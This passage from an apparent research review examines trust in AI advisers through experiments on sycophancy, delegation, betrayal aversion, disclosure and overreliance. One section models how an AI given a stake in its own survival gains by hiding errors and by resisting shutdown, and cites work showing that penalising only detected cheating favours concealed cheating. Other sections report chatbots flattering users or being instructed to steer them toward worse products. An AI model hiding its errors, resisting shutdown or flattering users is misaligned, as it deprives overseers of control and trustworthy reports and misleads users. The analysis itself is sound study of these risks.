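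The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a response that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot over eight rounds. All participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

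| Experiment | Participants | Effect of sycophancy on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 points | −1.45 points |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points | −1.03 points |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points | −0.49 points |

Participants also preferred the sycophantic responses. In the live chat and the experiment on style, they reported 6 to 8% more trust in the sycophantic AI's competence and 6 to 9% more in its integrity, and were 13% more likely to say they would return. In the imagined conflicts, participants therefore put more trust in the response that contradicted the human consensus, which is evidence of misplaced trust if the consensus was right. The live chat is weaker evidence because nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts,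 so some participants may have been right to feel vindicated.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so they cannot show how much of each difference came from flattery raising the ratings rather than criticism lowering them. They measured what people said they would do after a single session, and did not follow their relationships or use of AI afterwards. They also did not vary what the adviser or provider stood to lose. They therefore support the claim that, if users return more often to a system that flatters them, a provider that depends on returning users has an incentive to leave the flattery in. A human adviser who wants to keep a client has the same incentive, so sycophancy is better evidence that a stake rewards the wrong behavior than that there is no stake.

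### Whether people can trust an AI or only rely on it

Asking participants about an AI system's integrity assumes that the system could have integrity. If trusting someone means relying on their goodwill, as Annette Baier held, people can rely on an AI system but not trust it. When a system without goodwill fails, its user may be disappointed or angry, as with a faulty lift, but has no reason to feel betrayed.

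One answer is to define trust without goodwill. DeBardeleben defines it as willingness to delegate under uncertainty once somebody has assessed and limited the risk, and people can trust an AI system in that sense. A follower of Baier could reply that this only describes sensible reliance. Schneier agrees that there are two attitudes but calls both trust. Interpersonal trust concerns a friend's intentions, while social trust concerns the reliability of strangers and organisations, and rests mainly on laws and security technologies. An airline passenger does not need to know about the pilot's character, because the airline has to use trained and rested pilots. Schneier thinks AI systems can earn social trust, and that the danger is treating them as friends.

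Feeling betrayed may still make sense, because people build and run the system. Powers and colleagues describe "proxy trust", in which a technology stands in for the organisation that provides it. A user who learned that a company had knowingly kept a flattering model because it sold more subscriptions could reasonably feel betrayed by the company's staff. This is consistent with Baier's view, since those people could have shown goodwill and did not.

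The dispute affects what should count as evidence that advice is trustworthy. A friend's warmth is some evidence of goodwill, and so a reason to expect honest advice, but an AI system's warmth may show only that raters liked warm responses. A user can therefore learn more from the system's record of accuracy. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment seem to have partly drawn this distinction. They trusted the adviser's competence 0.56 points more, and its integrity 1.09 points more, when the researchers labelled identical replies as human rather than AI. But the replies influenced their judgment of the conflict just as much under either label.

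### Giving AI systems something to lose

Developers could try to supply the missing stake, most simply by mentioning one in the prompt. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, offered models tips or threatened them, and found no meaningful effect on their scores in difficult academic tests. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) similarly reports that, in four tasks, prompts that merely restated or emphasised the model's existing goal had little effect on its behaviour. Penalties that formed part of a task's payoffs, however, did change what models did. This fits the purchasing experiment, where the fine changed the cost of one of the options. But a penalty within a task is not a lasting loss to the system.

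To have a lasting stake, a system would need to keep some identity from one task to the next and prefer to continue operating or to keep a good reputation. DeBardeleben considers this possible in principle. He argues that most current systems lack durable preferences about themselves, and that a language model often starts each call with no memory of the last unless developers add memory. His main objection to such a stake is that a system with a strong interest in its own survival might conceal its faults or resist shutdown.

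Extending the condition for care shows how this would happen. Suppose a system loses 5,000 points when it is shut down, and operators discover half of its errors and shut it down for each one they find. The system then loses an average of 2,500 points per error. Care lowers the probability of error from 10% to 2%, which reduces the expected loss by 200 points. If the system loses 200 points by taking care, perhaps because it leaves tasks undone, the stake is just large enough to justify care.

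If the system can spend 500 points to hide an error, the chance of discovery falls from 50% to 10%. It then loses an average of 1,000 points per hidden error (500 for hiding it plus a tenth of the 5,000 lost in a shutdown), compared with 2,500 if it doesn't hide the error. Taking care is now worth only 80 points, too little for the system to keep doing it. The operators could restore care by raising the loss from shutdown to 20,000 points, but the system would then gain 7,500 points by hiding each error that still occurred. It would gain even more by preventing the shutdown, including one the operators wanted for an unrelated reason.

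People face the same temptation, but employers hold them to account with some success. Colleagues can report them, and many people would find it hard to live with a serious deception. Developers can't assume that an AI system has a similar conscience. Training can also encourage concealment in a system that has no interest in survival. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) shows mathematically that penalizing only the cheating a monitor detects can favor concealed cheating, and that also rewarding honest reports that a task is impossible can remove that advantage.

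The case for giving AI systems a stake is strongest in unfamiliar situations, where fear of a loss might prompt care that training had not taught. But giving them a stake is safe only if operators can detect errors that the system tries to hide and can shut the system down whatever it does. Operators who can detect errors that reliably could use this ability to improve the training directly, without giving the system a reason to resist them. Making the provider pay for errors also avoids giving the system a reason to resist, though a company can also profit from hiding faults.

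## Whether people notice that an AI adviser has nothing to lose

People may trust an AI system too much because they don't notice that it has nothing to lose, and they treat it like an adviser who shares their losses. Researchers have tested this only indirectly, by varying who gives advice or makes a decision, and what that party earns.

### Delegating investments to algorithms and professionals

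The closest test is a Swedish experiment, *Delegation Decisions in Finance* (Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 550 people from the general working population as clients, and 408 finance professionals. Each client made 25 investment decisions, dividing 100 kronor (about $11) among two or five assets whose returns depended on a coin toss. Clients could then keep their own decisions or hand them all to a delegate, whose decisions would determine the client's pay. The researchers randomly assigned each client one type of delegate and explained how that delegate was paid.

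| Delegate | What the delegate earned | Clients offered this delegate | Clients who delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment algorithm | Nothing | 182 | 37.9% |
| Professional with aligned pay | The same amount as the client | 185 | 25.9% |
| Professional on fixed pay | 200 kronor, whatever the result | 183 | 16.9% |

All three differences are statistically significant. Aligned pay raised delegation to the professionals by 9 percentage points, so clients clearly noticed what the professionals stood to gain. Yet delegation to the algorithm, which had no stake, was another 12 points higher. If clients had applied the same reasoning to the algorithm, they should have delegated to it at a rate closer to that for the professional on fixed pay.

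However, the researchers told clients that the algorithm would maximise their expected profit at whatever risk level they chose. For example, if one asset returned 2.40 kronor per krona on heads, another returned 0.80 on tails, and each otherwise returned nothing, the lowest risk level split 100 kronor into 25 for the first and 75 for the second, which guaranteed 60 kronor. The highest level put all 100 in the first, for an even chance of 240 kronor or nothing. Clients had little reason to care that the algorithm had no stake, because a program that follows a fixed rule can't save effort by being careless. A chatbot's advice doesn't come with a guarantee that it will maximise expected profit at the user's chosen risk level.

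Outside the experiment, the same people seemed to prefer professionals. The 405 with some investing experience rated how much they delegated to professionals at 3.4 on average, and how much they delegated to algorithms at 1.7. Holzmeister and colleagues suggest that banks seldom promoted such algorithms, and that some participants may trust an algorithm built by researchers more than one built by a bank. If so, those participants were thinking about the provider's interests as well as the software.

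Clients might also delegate in order to have someone to blame. Participants who said they more readily blamed others for their own accidents were also more likely to delegate. An increase of one standard deviation in this tendency raised the odds of delegating to the professional on fixed pay by 60%, to the algorithm by 36%, and to the professional with aligned pay by 16%. Only the 60% increase is statistically significant on its own, and the three do not differ reliably from each other. This tendency therefore helps explain why people delegated, but not why they preferred the algorithm.

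In moral decisions, shifting responsibility may matter more. Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave participants a real choice about donations, modelled on the trolley problem, and found that they delegated it more often to AI than to another person. *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch's (2026) survey of experiments, describes related work by Feier and colleagues in which people who had delegated a task that turned out badly were treated more leniently if the delegate was a machine, but not if it was a person. People who fear criticism could therefore have a reason to choose a machine even if they expect it to do no better.

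### Trust when neither adviser has a stake

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which neither the human nor the AI advisers had a stake in the outcome. Some of the 572 participants served as the human advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, one group discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, another discussed it with a fellow participant, and a third received no advice.

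Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by an average of 0.92 standard deviations. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI conversation would get a higher trust rating than a randomly chosen human one about 74% of the time. Participants also found the AI more rational and its advice more convincing. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. When advisers suggested an amount, the averages were almost identical, at £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for the humans.

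A difference in stakes cannot explain the gap in trust, because neither adviser gained or lost by the donation. Human advisers could forfeit their payment for abusive messages, but not for poor advice. The lack of a stake may still have affected how hard the human advisers tried. They wrote 65 words per conversation on average, while the AI wrote 525. As the condition for care predicts, people whose pay does not depend on the result have little reason to do extra work, whereas an AI system saves nothing by writing less. Participants may have placed more trust in advisers who visibly made more effort, but Maier and colleagues could not test this because they did not vary the advisers' pay.

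The AI also affirmed what the participant wanted to do more often, in 87% of conversations compared with 47% for human advisers. Participants who saw their adviser as more agreeable also tended to see it as less manipulative, with a correlation of about −0.4 for both kinds of adviser. Sycophancy, which training can produce, may therefore make an adviser seem to have no ulterior motive.

Only 64% of the participants who talked to a human believed they had, but the main results were the same among those who believed it. No donation was objectively correct, so the ratings also cannot show that trust in the AI was misplaced.

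### The extra cost of betrayal

People may find an AI system's errors easier to accept because it gains nothing by making them. *Betrayal aversion* is a reluctance to take a risk when another person, rather than chance, determines the outcome. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, measured it by having people choose between a guaranteed $10 and a gamble that paid either $15 or $8. In the trust game, a second player decided the gamble's outcome, earning $15 if the first player got $15 and $22 if the first player got $8. In another version, a draw from an urn decided the outcome, and the second player received the same sums. The third version was a plain lottery with no second player.

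Participants stated the lowest probability of winning $15 at which they would gamble. Someone who cared only about average winnings would accept any probability above (10 − 8)/(15 − 8), or about 29%. On average, participants required 54% in the trust game, 32% when a draw from an urn set the payoffs for two players, and 37% in the plain lottery.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser's model explains the difference by making a bad outcome feel worse when it involves betrayal. Let *x* be the dollar value that a participant attaches to the bad outcome, and *m* the lowest probability they accept. For someone who is otherwise indifferent to risk, *m* = (10 − *x*)/(15 − *x*), which rearranges to:

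*x* = (10 − 15*m*)/(1 − *m*)

An *m* of 0.32 gives an *x* of about $7.65, close to the real payment of $8, while an *m* of 0.54 gives about $4.13. On these averages, betrayal felt like losing another $3.50. The experiment was small, with 25 to 31 decision-makers in each version. But Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, in *Betrayal Aversion*, found the same general pattern across six countries, including Brazil, China and Oman.

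Experimenters can remove the possibility of betrayal from a trust game without changing the payoffs by having a computer make the partner's decision. *Trust Games and Beyond*, a review of such experiments, describes a brain-imaging study by Aimone and colleagues that did this. A human partner received the money in every round, but in some rounds a computer made the partner's decision at random. Participants trusted in 63% of rounds when the computer decided and 49% when the person did, though the difference was driven by men. The review also cites contrary evidence from Fetchenhauer and Dunning, who compared a trust game with an equivalent lottery.

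If people treat a chatbot like the urn, they may accept a higher risk of error from it than from a human adviser. Someone who correctly believes that both are right 40% of the time could sensibly follow the chatbot's advice and reject the human's. They would rely more on the chatbot without overestimating its accuracy, so this behaviour alone wouldn't show misplaced trust.

A chatbot differs from an urn because a company may profit from its advice, so users who think about the provider may still fear betrayal. According to *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, some definitions of betrayal require a person who intends to gain, while others include a safety device that causes the harm it should prevent, such as a dangerous airbag. Under the broader definitions, a medical chatbot that made a patient's condition worse could also betray them.

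Aimone and Houser's *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion* (2011) found that groups with betrayal-averse members achieved more reciprocity and more profitable exchange than groups without them. Wariness may encourage other people to behave well, but it gives no such incentive to a chatbot with no interests, though it may influence the provider.

### Advice with a person involved

Some customers follow AI advice more readily when a person is involved. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks. They built a model that advised customers on investing in personal loans. In a second version, the bank's advisers had the final say over the advice. The advisers changed many recommendations without lowering the average quality of the advice.

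The researchers then approached customers in a branch and gave them money to invest. After making initial choices, each customer received the AI's advice, the joint advice of banker and AI, or the same joint advice presented as the banker's alone. Customers followed the joint advice more closely than the AI's alone, especially on riskier loans. Hiding the AI's part in the joint advice made no significant difference, so customers did not seem to think that combining banker and AI improved the advice. A further online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement made people feel more comfortable with the decision.

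That comfort could come from knowing that a banker has a job and a reputation to lose. But Yang and colleagues did not vary the banker's stake, so it could equally come from human warmth. Following the joint advice more closely left customers better off financially. The AI's advice was on average no worse, so customers who held back from it were probably relying on it too little.

Whether the adviser is a person may matter most before people see the advice. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports three experiments in which 1,176 people followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a financial professional's. When they could choose an adviser freely, most still chose the professional. Merkle attributes this to doubts about AI's abilities, which people resolve only when they see its recommendations. The human and AI recommendations could differ in quality,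 so people may have followed ChatGPT because it gave better advice.

People can also place their trust in the person even when an AI system corrects that person's mistake. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, showed 157 people a simulated session with an academic adviser. In some sessions the adviser missed that the student had chosen an invalid course. The adviser later found the error by checking a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check the schedule, or received an automatic warning from the assistant. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

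Participants trusted the human adviser less after an error and were less willing to use the adviser again. They rated the adviser lower on integrity and benevolence as well as expertise, although the mistake was one of competence. Their trust in the AI assistant did not rise significantly when it caught the error. Kim and colleagues suggest that people continued to hold the human responsible, but did not ask participants about this. The AI never made a mistake, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have forgiven it more easily. People would expect an adviser to lose trust after an error whether or not the adviser had anything to lose.

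*Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026), published by the Dutch pension research network Netspar, describes a trust game in which lenders could make a decision themselves or delegate it. Lenders were more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a person. Borrowers were less likely to repay after delegation, and the drop was larger when the delegate was an algorithm, even with the same monetary incentives. The explanation given is the lender's apparent lack of effort and involvement.

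The borrowers noticed the lender's lack of effort rather than the algorithm's lack of a stake. Lenders may not have expected this reaction when they chose the algorithm. If so, they misjudged how delegating would affect borrowers, even if they judged the algorithm's performance correctly.

### Paying the provider to mislead

A stronger test is to tell people that the AI's provider profits from their choice. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) did this in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, with a choice between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. Fund A charged 2 units for each purchase and took 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units and took 3%. For somebody investing 45 units a period, A is better however the market moves, because the fees leave (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 units with A and (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8 with B before any market movement. For somebody investing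 100 units, B is better, at 91.2 units against 89.2.

The researchers gave some investors a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini and randomly instructed it to promote one of the funds. They told some of these investors that the chatbot belonged to their bank, which would receive a bonus depending on their choice, and presented it neutrally to the rest. Another participant played the bank and earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund. A further group of investors received advice from other participants, who could earn the same bonus, and were told so. But investors never learned the size of the bonus or which fund earned it.

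| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, bonus disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human on commission, bonus disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. A chatbot promoting the worse fund cut that share by almost half, and disclosing the bank's bonus made no detectable difference. Each cell of the table had about 300 investors, so disclosure could have protected about 10% of them without the experiment reliably detecting it. That effect would still have been much smaller than the chatbot's influence.

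Each chatbot promoted a fund chosen at random, so its recommendation alone was no evidence of which fund was better. Averaged across the two columns, investors made good choices 61% of the time with the neutral chatbot and 63% with the bank's, about the same as with no advice. They would have needed to check the fee calculations to benefit from the advice without being misled.

The human advisers on commission may have had less influence than the bank's chatbot because they argued less well, rather than because people suspected them and trusted the chatbot. Greubel and colleagues had a language model rate how persuasive each conversation was, and its ratings accounted for a considerable part of the difference in influence. Professional financial advisers also came closer to matching the chatbot's influence than other participants did. The researchers had no group of human advisers without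 a commission, so they could not measure how much disclosure weakened human advice.

Earlier research shows that disclosure can damage trust in human advisers. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, found in six experiments with 1,766 participants that disclosing a conflict of interest made participants think worse of an adviser's character, even when the advice was good. This contrasts with the finding on the bank's chatbot, although Sah and Feiler measured opinions of the adviser and Greubel and colleagues measured choices.

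Shopping experiments give similar results to the fund experiment. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 people and five leading language models. When the researchers instructed the models to promote sponsored products, 61.2% of participants chose one, compared with 22.4% of those using an ordinary search page. When the chatbot's display only placed sponsored items first, 26.8% chose one, so most of the increase came from the conversation. An explicit warning and a "Sponsored" label did not appear to protect shoppers.

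Other wording may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its persuasiveness. Telling users that the chatbot is trying to change their minds is more direct than telling them that a bank may earn a bonus, which leaves them to work out how the bonus might affect the advice.

### Why people might disregard the missing stake

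People may not think about what an AI system has to lose. They may instead notice that it has no interests and see this as an advantage, or pay attention only to how competent it seems. The three explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if the advice stayed equally good.

| Change | People overlook the missing stake | People value freedom from self-interest | People judge competence alone | Result |
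|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind users that the system loses nothing by being wrong | Reliance falls | Reliance stays the same or rises | No change | Not tested in these experiments |
| Disclose that the provider profits from the user's choice | Reliance falls | Reliance falls | No change | No detectable change for Greubel and colleagues |
| Involve a human adviser | No change | Reliance falls | No change | Reliance rose for Yang and colleagues |

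Some evidence suggests that people value freedom from self-interest. In a student thesis with 191 observations, Hallak Vanucci found that people generally trusted human advisers more but considered automated ones freer of conflicts of interest. Irlenbusch describes a recruitment experiment by Avery and colleagues in which telling candidates that AI would assess them raised the rate at which women completed applications by about 30 percentage points relative to men. The women may have expected less bias from the AI than from a human recruiter.

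But people do not always see AI as impartial. According to PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026), players in five economic games expected ChatGPT to be self-serving and less fair than a person, and cooperated less with it. ChatGPT was the other player in those games rather than an adviser, so participants had more reason to see it as a competitor. The fund experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that people relied on the chatbot because they thought it was disinterested, since news of the bank's bonus should then have weakened its influence.

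Competence fits that result best, if it means how good the advice appears. Investors seem to have judged the chatbot by its arguments, and Merkle's participants followed ChatGPT more than they expected to once they saw its recommendations. But competence can't explain why the savings bank's customers preferred advice involving a banker when they did not think it was better, or why Kim and colleagues' participants gave the AI no extra credit for catching an error. It fits the Swedish clients' preference for aligned pay only if they thought such pay would make professionals choose better investments.

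The experiments only partly support the claim that people overlook unequal stakes. People respond to a human delegate's pay, and they can disregard a provider's financial interest even when following its chatbot costs them money. But earning a bonus for steering a customer is different from having nothing to lose when the advice is wrong. To test the claim directly, researchers could tell some users, but not others, that the provider pays for its system's errors. The payment should go to someone other than the user, because compensating users would reduce their own risk, and that alone could make them rely on the system more.

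A trial that Webb (2026) registered in January, *AI & Delegation and Source Labelling*, could help explain why people follow or override an AI adviser. Participants choose credit cards, receive feedback from either a bank adviser or an AI adviser, and then accept or override a recommendation from the same source. Webb plans to measure how competent, benevolent and honest they think the adviser is, and whether they see a conflict of interest. If people who follow the AI rate it highly for competence but not for benevolence, they are probably judging its ability rather than its motives.

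## Whether people rely on AI more carefully when they have more to lose

People with more at stake have more reason to check an AI system's answers, so they should overrely on it less. The opposing claim is that people calibrate their trust worse as their own stake grows, which would make them overrely more. Researchers have tested the effect of stakes by offering people larger bonuses, describing errors as life-threatening, or standing them on a virtual ramp 70 metres up. The AI system had nothing to lose in any of these experiments, so raising the user's stake also widened the gap between the user's stake and the system's, and the results cannot separate the two effects.

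### When effort pays for the user

Suppose a user can either accept an AI system's answer at once or work out their own. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, compare what a rational user can expect from each choice. Let *A* be the probability that the AI is right, and *H* the probability that the user would be right alone. A right answer gains the user *G*, a wrong one loses them *L*, and working out an answer takes effort worth *e*. Accepting brings *AG* − (1 − *A*)*L* on average, and working alone brings *HG* − (1 − *H*)*L* − *e*. The user therefore does at least as well by accepting when:

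*A* ≥ *H* − *e*/(*G* + *L*)

Suppose a user working alone would be right 80% of the time, an AI is right 70% of the time, and doing the work takes effort worth $1. If *G* and *L* add up to $4, the threshold for accepting the AI's answer is 80% − 25% = 55%, so the user accepts the less accurate answer to save effort. If they add up to $20, the threshold is 80% − 5% = 75%, so the user does the work. The user's choice changes at $10. Holstein and colleagues count accepting the AI's answer at the lower stake as overreliance, even though the user knows both probabilities and is acting sensibly.

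The stake appears only in the last term, so the threshold never rises above *H*. A user who would be right only 60% of the time without the AI should follow it however much is at stake. A user who wrongly thinks the AI is right 90% of the time will also follow it at any stake, unless having more to lose prompts them to check its accuracy. Higher stakes should therefore reduce overreliance that comes from saving effort, but may have little effect when users overestimate the AI's accuracy.

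A maze experiment supports the point about effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked people which of four exits was the way out of a large maze, and showed them an AI suggestion that was sometimes wrong. Each participant solved some mazes for a bonus of $0.01 per correct answer and others for $0.50. Participants followed fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger. Tracing a path through a maze is tedious but shows whether the suggestion is right, so extra effort could reveal the AI's errors.

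Making the AI's answers easier to check also reduced overreliance, even when people earned the same flat fee whatever they answered. In the largest mazes, highlighting the AI's proposed path helped, but a written list of left and right turns did not. In one version, the path turned blue wherever it had crossed a wall, which made the error obvious. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion.

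Holstein and colleagues changed what people earned money for but kept the maximum payment at £1.80. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned £0.06 for each correct answer. A second earned £0.03, plus £0.03 if they had worked out the answer themselves. The third earned £0.03, plus £0.06 if they had worked out the answer themselves on an image where the AI had low confidence.

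The first group accepted the AI's answer without trying the image themselves 51% of the time, compared with 13% in the second group and 20% in the third. Accuracy was similar across the groups, at 64%, 63% and 65%. Both bonuses made people reject the AI more often on images where it was better than they were. Some participants in the second group admitted that they chose to "solve" an image and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. The experiment shows that money can greatly change how much people rely on AI without improving calibration, but it did not test a larger stake.

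### Risk on the road and at a virtual height

Drivers in a simulator became much more cautious when the risk was higher. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people drove a car that steered itself along a motorway. They could watch YouTube videos on a tablet but remained responsible for safety. The first drive was in sunshine, with highly reliable automation. On the second, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and the researchers told drivers that half their payment depended on how well they drove, though everyone received the full amount.

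Average trust fell from 5.7 to 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. Drivers took manual control 3.3 times per drive instead of 1.3, and spent 27% of their time looking at the tablet instead of 42%. All three differences were statistically significant.

The drivers may have been reacting to the swerves rather than to the stake. A car that drifts towards the next lane gives its driver good reason to trust it less, even when the driver has nothing to lose. Drivers took control two more times on average in a drive with four swerves, so a reaction to every second swerve would account for the whole increase. Ebinger and colleagues included the swerves deliberately, because they define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. That definition is reasonable, but a stake is only the severity, and the experiment cannot show the effect of severity alone.

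The safer drive also always came first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order worked against their result, since people usually trust automation more as they use it. Drivers also responded quickly to what the car did. In a third drive, trust dropped by roughly a third when the car swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds, then recovered once the car drove normally again.

Ebinger and colleagues also cite a virtual-reality experiment that comes closer to varying severity alone. Its 65 participants played operators on another planet who had to cross a ramp to repair equipment. They first had to diagnose the atmosphere and apply the right protective coating, or the ramp would crack and they would fall. The ramp was half a metre above the ground in some rounds and 70 metres in others. Some participants had an automated system that gave a full diagnosis, which they could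 verify by taking readings themselves. The rest had one that only narrowed down the possibilities.

Participants felt more at risk at 70 metres, but they trusted the system equally at both heights. Those with the full diagnosis took more of the readings needed to verify it when they were higher up. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model allows for this difference between trust and behaviour. Participants with the simpler system took about the same number of readings at both heights, because they needed them to reach a diagnosis.

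People who checked more in the virtual-reality experiment were being more careful. But the system never made a mistake, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have followed fewer wrong diagnoses.

### Higher stakes and more overreliance in a diagnosis task

The clearest evidence that higher stakes can worsen calibration comes from a small experiment with invented medical images. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked people to diagnose "Blockies", virtual creatures made of eight blocks, from symptoms in their shape, posture and colour. A creature with two or more symptoms had a bone disease. After a tutorial, participants diagnosed 40 images alone. They then saw the same 40 in a different order, with advice from an AI that was right about 28 of them. Pilot tests suggested that people did not notice the repetition.

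| | Lower stakes (24 people) | Higher stakes (28 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Promised bonus | £1.50 | £4.50 |
| Accuracy needed to keep all of it | 90% not required; 75% was enough | 90% |
| Accuracy at which it reached zero | 60% | 75% |
| Description of the disease | Mild, with low-risk treatment | Life-threatening, with invasive treatment |

Johnson expected the higher-stakes group to take longer, be more accurate, overrely less and trust the AI less. When they had AI advice, they took longer over each diagnosis than the other group. But they were no more accurate, and they overrelied more, which Johnson measured as the share of wrong diagnoses in the 12 cases where the AI was wrong. The effect size for overreliance was *r* = 0.27, where 0 means no difference and 0.3 is conventionally medium. The median trust rating was 3.38 out of 5 in both groups.

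Overreliance was costly for the higher-stakes group. Someone who followed every piece of advice would score 70%. If the bonus shrank steadily between the two limits, they would keep £1.00 of the £1.50 in the lower-stakes group but lose the whole £4.50 in the higher-stakes group. Participants had some evidence of the AI's accuracy, because the practice round had shown them its advice alongside the true diagnoses.

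A second measure covers only the images that a participant had diagnosed correctly alone and the AI then got wrong. The median participant kept the right answer in 42% of these cases under lower stakes and 33% under higher stakes. When the participant had been wrong and the AI was right, the median participant switched to the right answer in 61% of cases under lower stakes and 67% under higher stakes. Both differences suggest that participants followed the AI more under higher stakes, whether it was right or wrong, but neither was statistically significant.

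Johnson also examined whether taking longer helped people resist wrong advice. Under lower stakes, one standard deviation of extra time roughly tripled the odds that a participant kept a correct diagnosis (odds ratio 3.09). Under higher stakes, the odds ratio was about 1 (3.09 × 0.32), so extra time was associated with neither better nor worse resistance. This is a weaker conclusion than Johnson's summary, which describes people as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated.

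All of these results are uncertain because the study had only 52 people. The overreliance result only just reached the usual threshold of *p* = 0.05, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear by chance about one time in twenty if stakes had no effect. The measure of keeping a correct diagnosis had the same effect size but just missed the threshold, at *p* = 0.054. Johnson compared the groups on accuracy, overreliance and underreliance, and three independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 14% of the time. Johnson also reports a significant difference in time of 0.44 standard deviations, but with groups of 24 and 28, a difference of that size would ordinarily give a *p*-value of about 0.12, which is above the threshold.

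The small sample also weakens the finding that trust did not change. An experiment of this size would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation more than half the time.

The two groups may not have felt different stakes, either. Both gave a median answer of 5 out of 5 when asked how important the task was. One group also had a much harder target to reach. A person who needs 90% and doubts their own judgment may rely on the AI because of the target, even if the money hardly matters to them.

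### Money at stake and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Three much larger experiments gave people the option of not answering. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked participants six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. Some participants had access to the AI's answers and others did not. Within each group, some earned $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer, while the rest had no money at stake.

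The first of these experiments had 812 participants, who were told about the payments once. The second had 843, who were reminded before every question. The third had 853, and the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for people with no money at stake and the second is for people with money at stake.

| | 812 people | 843 people | 853 people |
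|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for AI advice, out of six | 5.4 → 4.9 | 5.3 → 4.5 | Advice always shown |
| Declined to answer, with AI | 1% → 2% | 2% → 8% | 1% → 7% |
| Declined to answer, without AI | 17% → 21% | 32% → 41% | 35% → 39% |
| Answered correctly, with AI | 10% → 17% | 11% → 16% | 7% → 14% |
| Answered correctly, without AI | 28% → 33% | 28% → 27% | 27% → 27% |

Having money at stake made people ask for advice less often and, when they had access to the AI, answer correctly more often. With frequent reminders, it also made them more willing to say they didn't know. All of these changes reduced overreliance, but they were small compared with the effect of having AI advice at all. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on how often people declined to answer, but they did not find this in any of the three experiments.

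Participants with AI access still relied on it too much when money was at stake, and they lost money as a result. A right answer earned as much as a wrong one lost, so answering was worthwhile only with a better than even chance of being right. In the experiment with 843 people, those with both AI and money at stake got 16% right and 76% wrong, which amounts to a loss of about $0.36 over six questions. People without AI lost about $0.03, mostly because they declined to answer much more often.

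Participants' confidence explains why they kept answering. In the experiment with 812 people, those with no AI and no money at stake had an average confidence of 30 out of 100 and got 28% right. With AI, average confidence was 76 without money at stake and 74 with it, though people got only 10% and 17% right. Someone who believes they have a 74% chance of being right should answer whether the stake is ten cents or a thousand dollars. As in the model of effort, a larger stake gives people a reason to take care but does not show them that their belief is wrong.

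The AI was nearly always wrong, so any drop in reliance counted as an improvement. The experiments therefore cannot show whether people became better at spotting errors or warier of all advice. Marcoccia and colleagues also did not record whether participants looked up the answers elsewhere, which may be how some of them correctly overrode the AI.

### Performance pay and a more accurate algorithm

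Higher stakes can also make people rely more on an algorithm, which may be an improvement when the algorithm performs better than they do. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026) had almost 1,500 people estimate the nightly price of Airbnb apartments in Vienna. Some received a fixed payment, some were paid for accuracy, and others competed in a tournament. Two-thirds of the participants saw an algorithm's estimate after giving their own and could then revise theirs.

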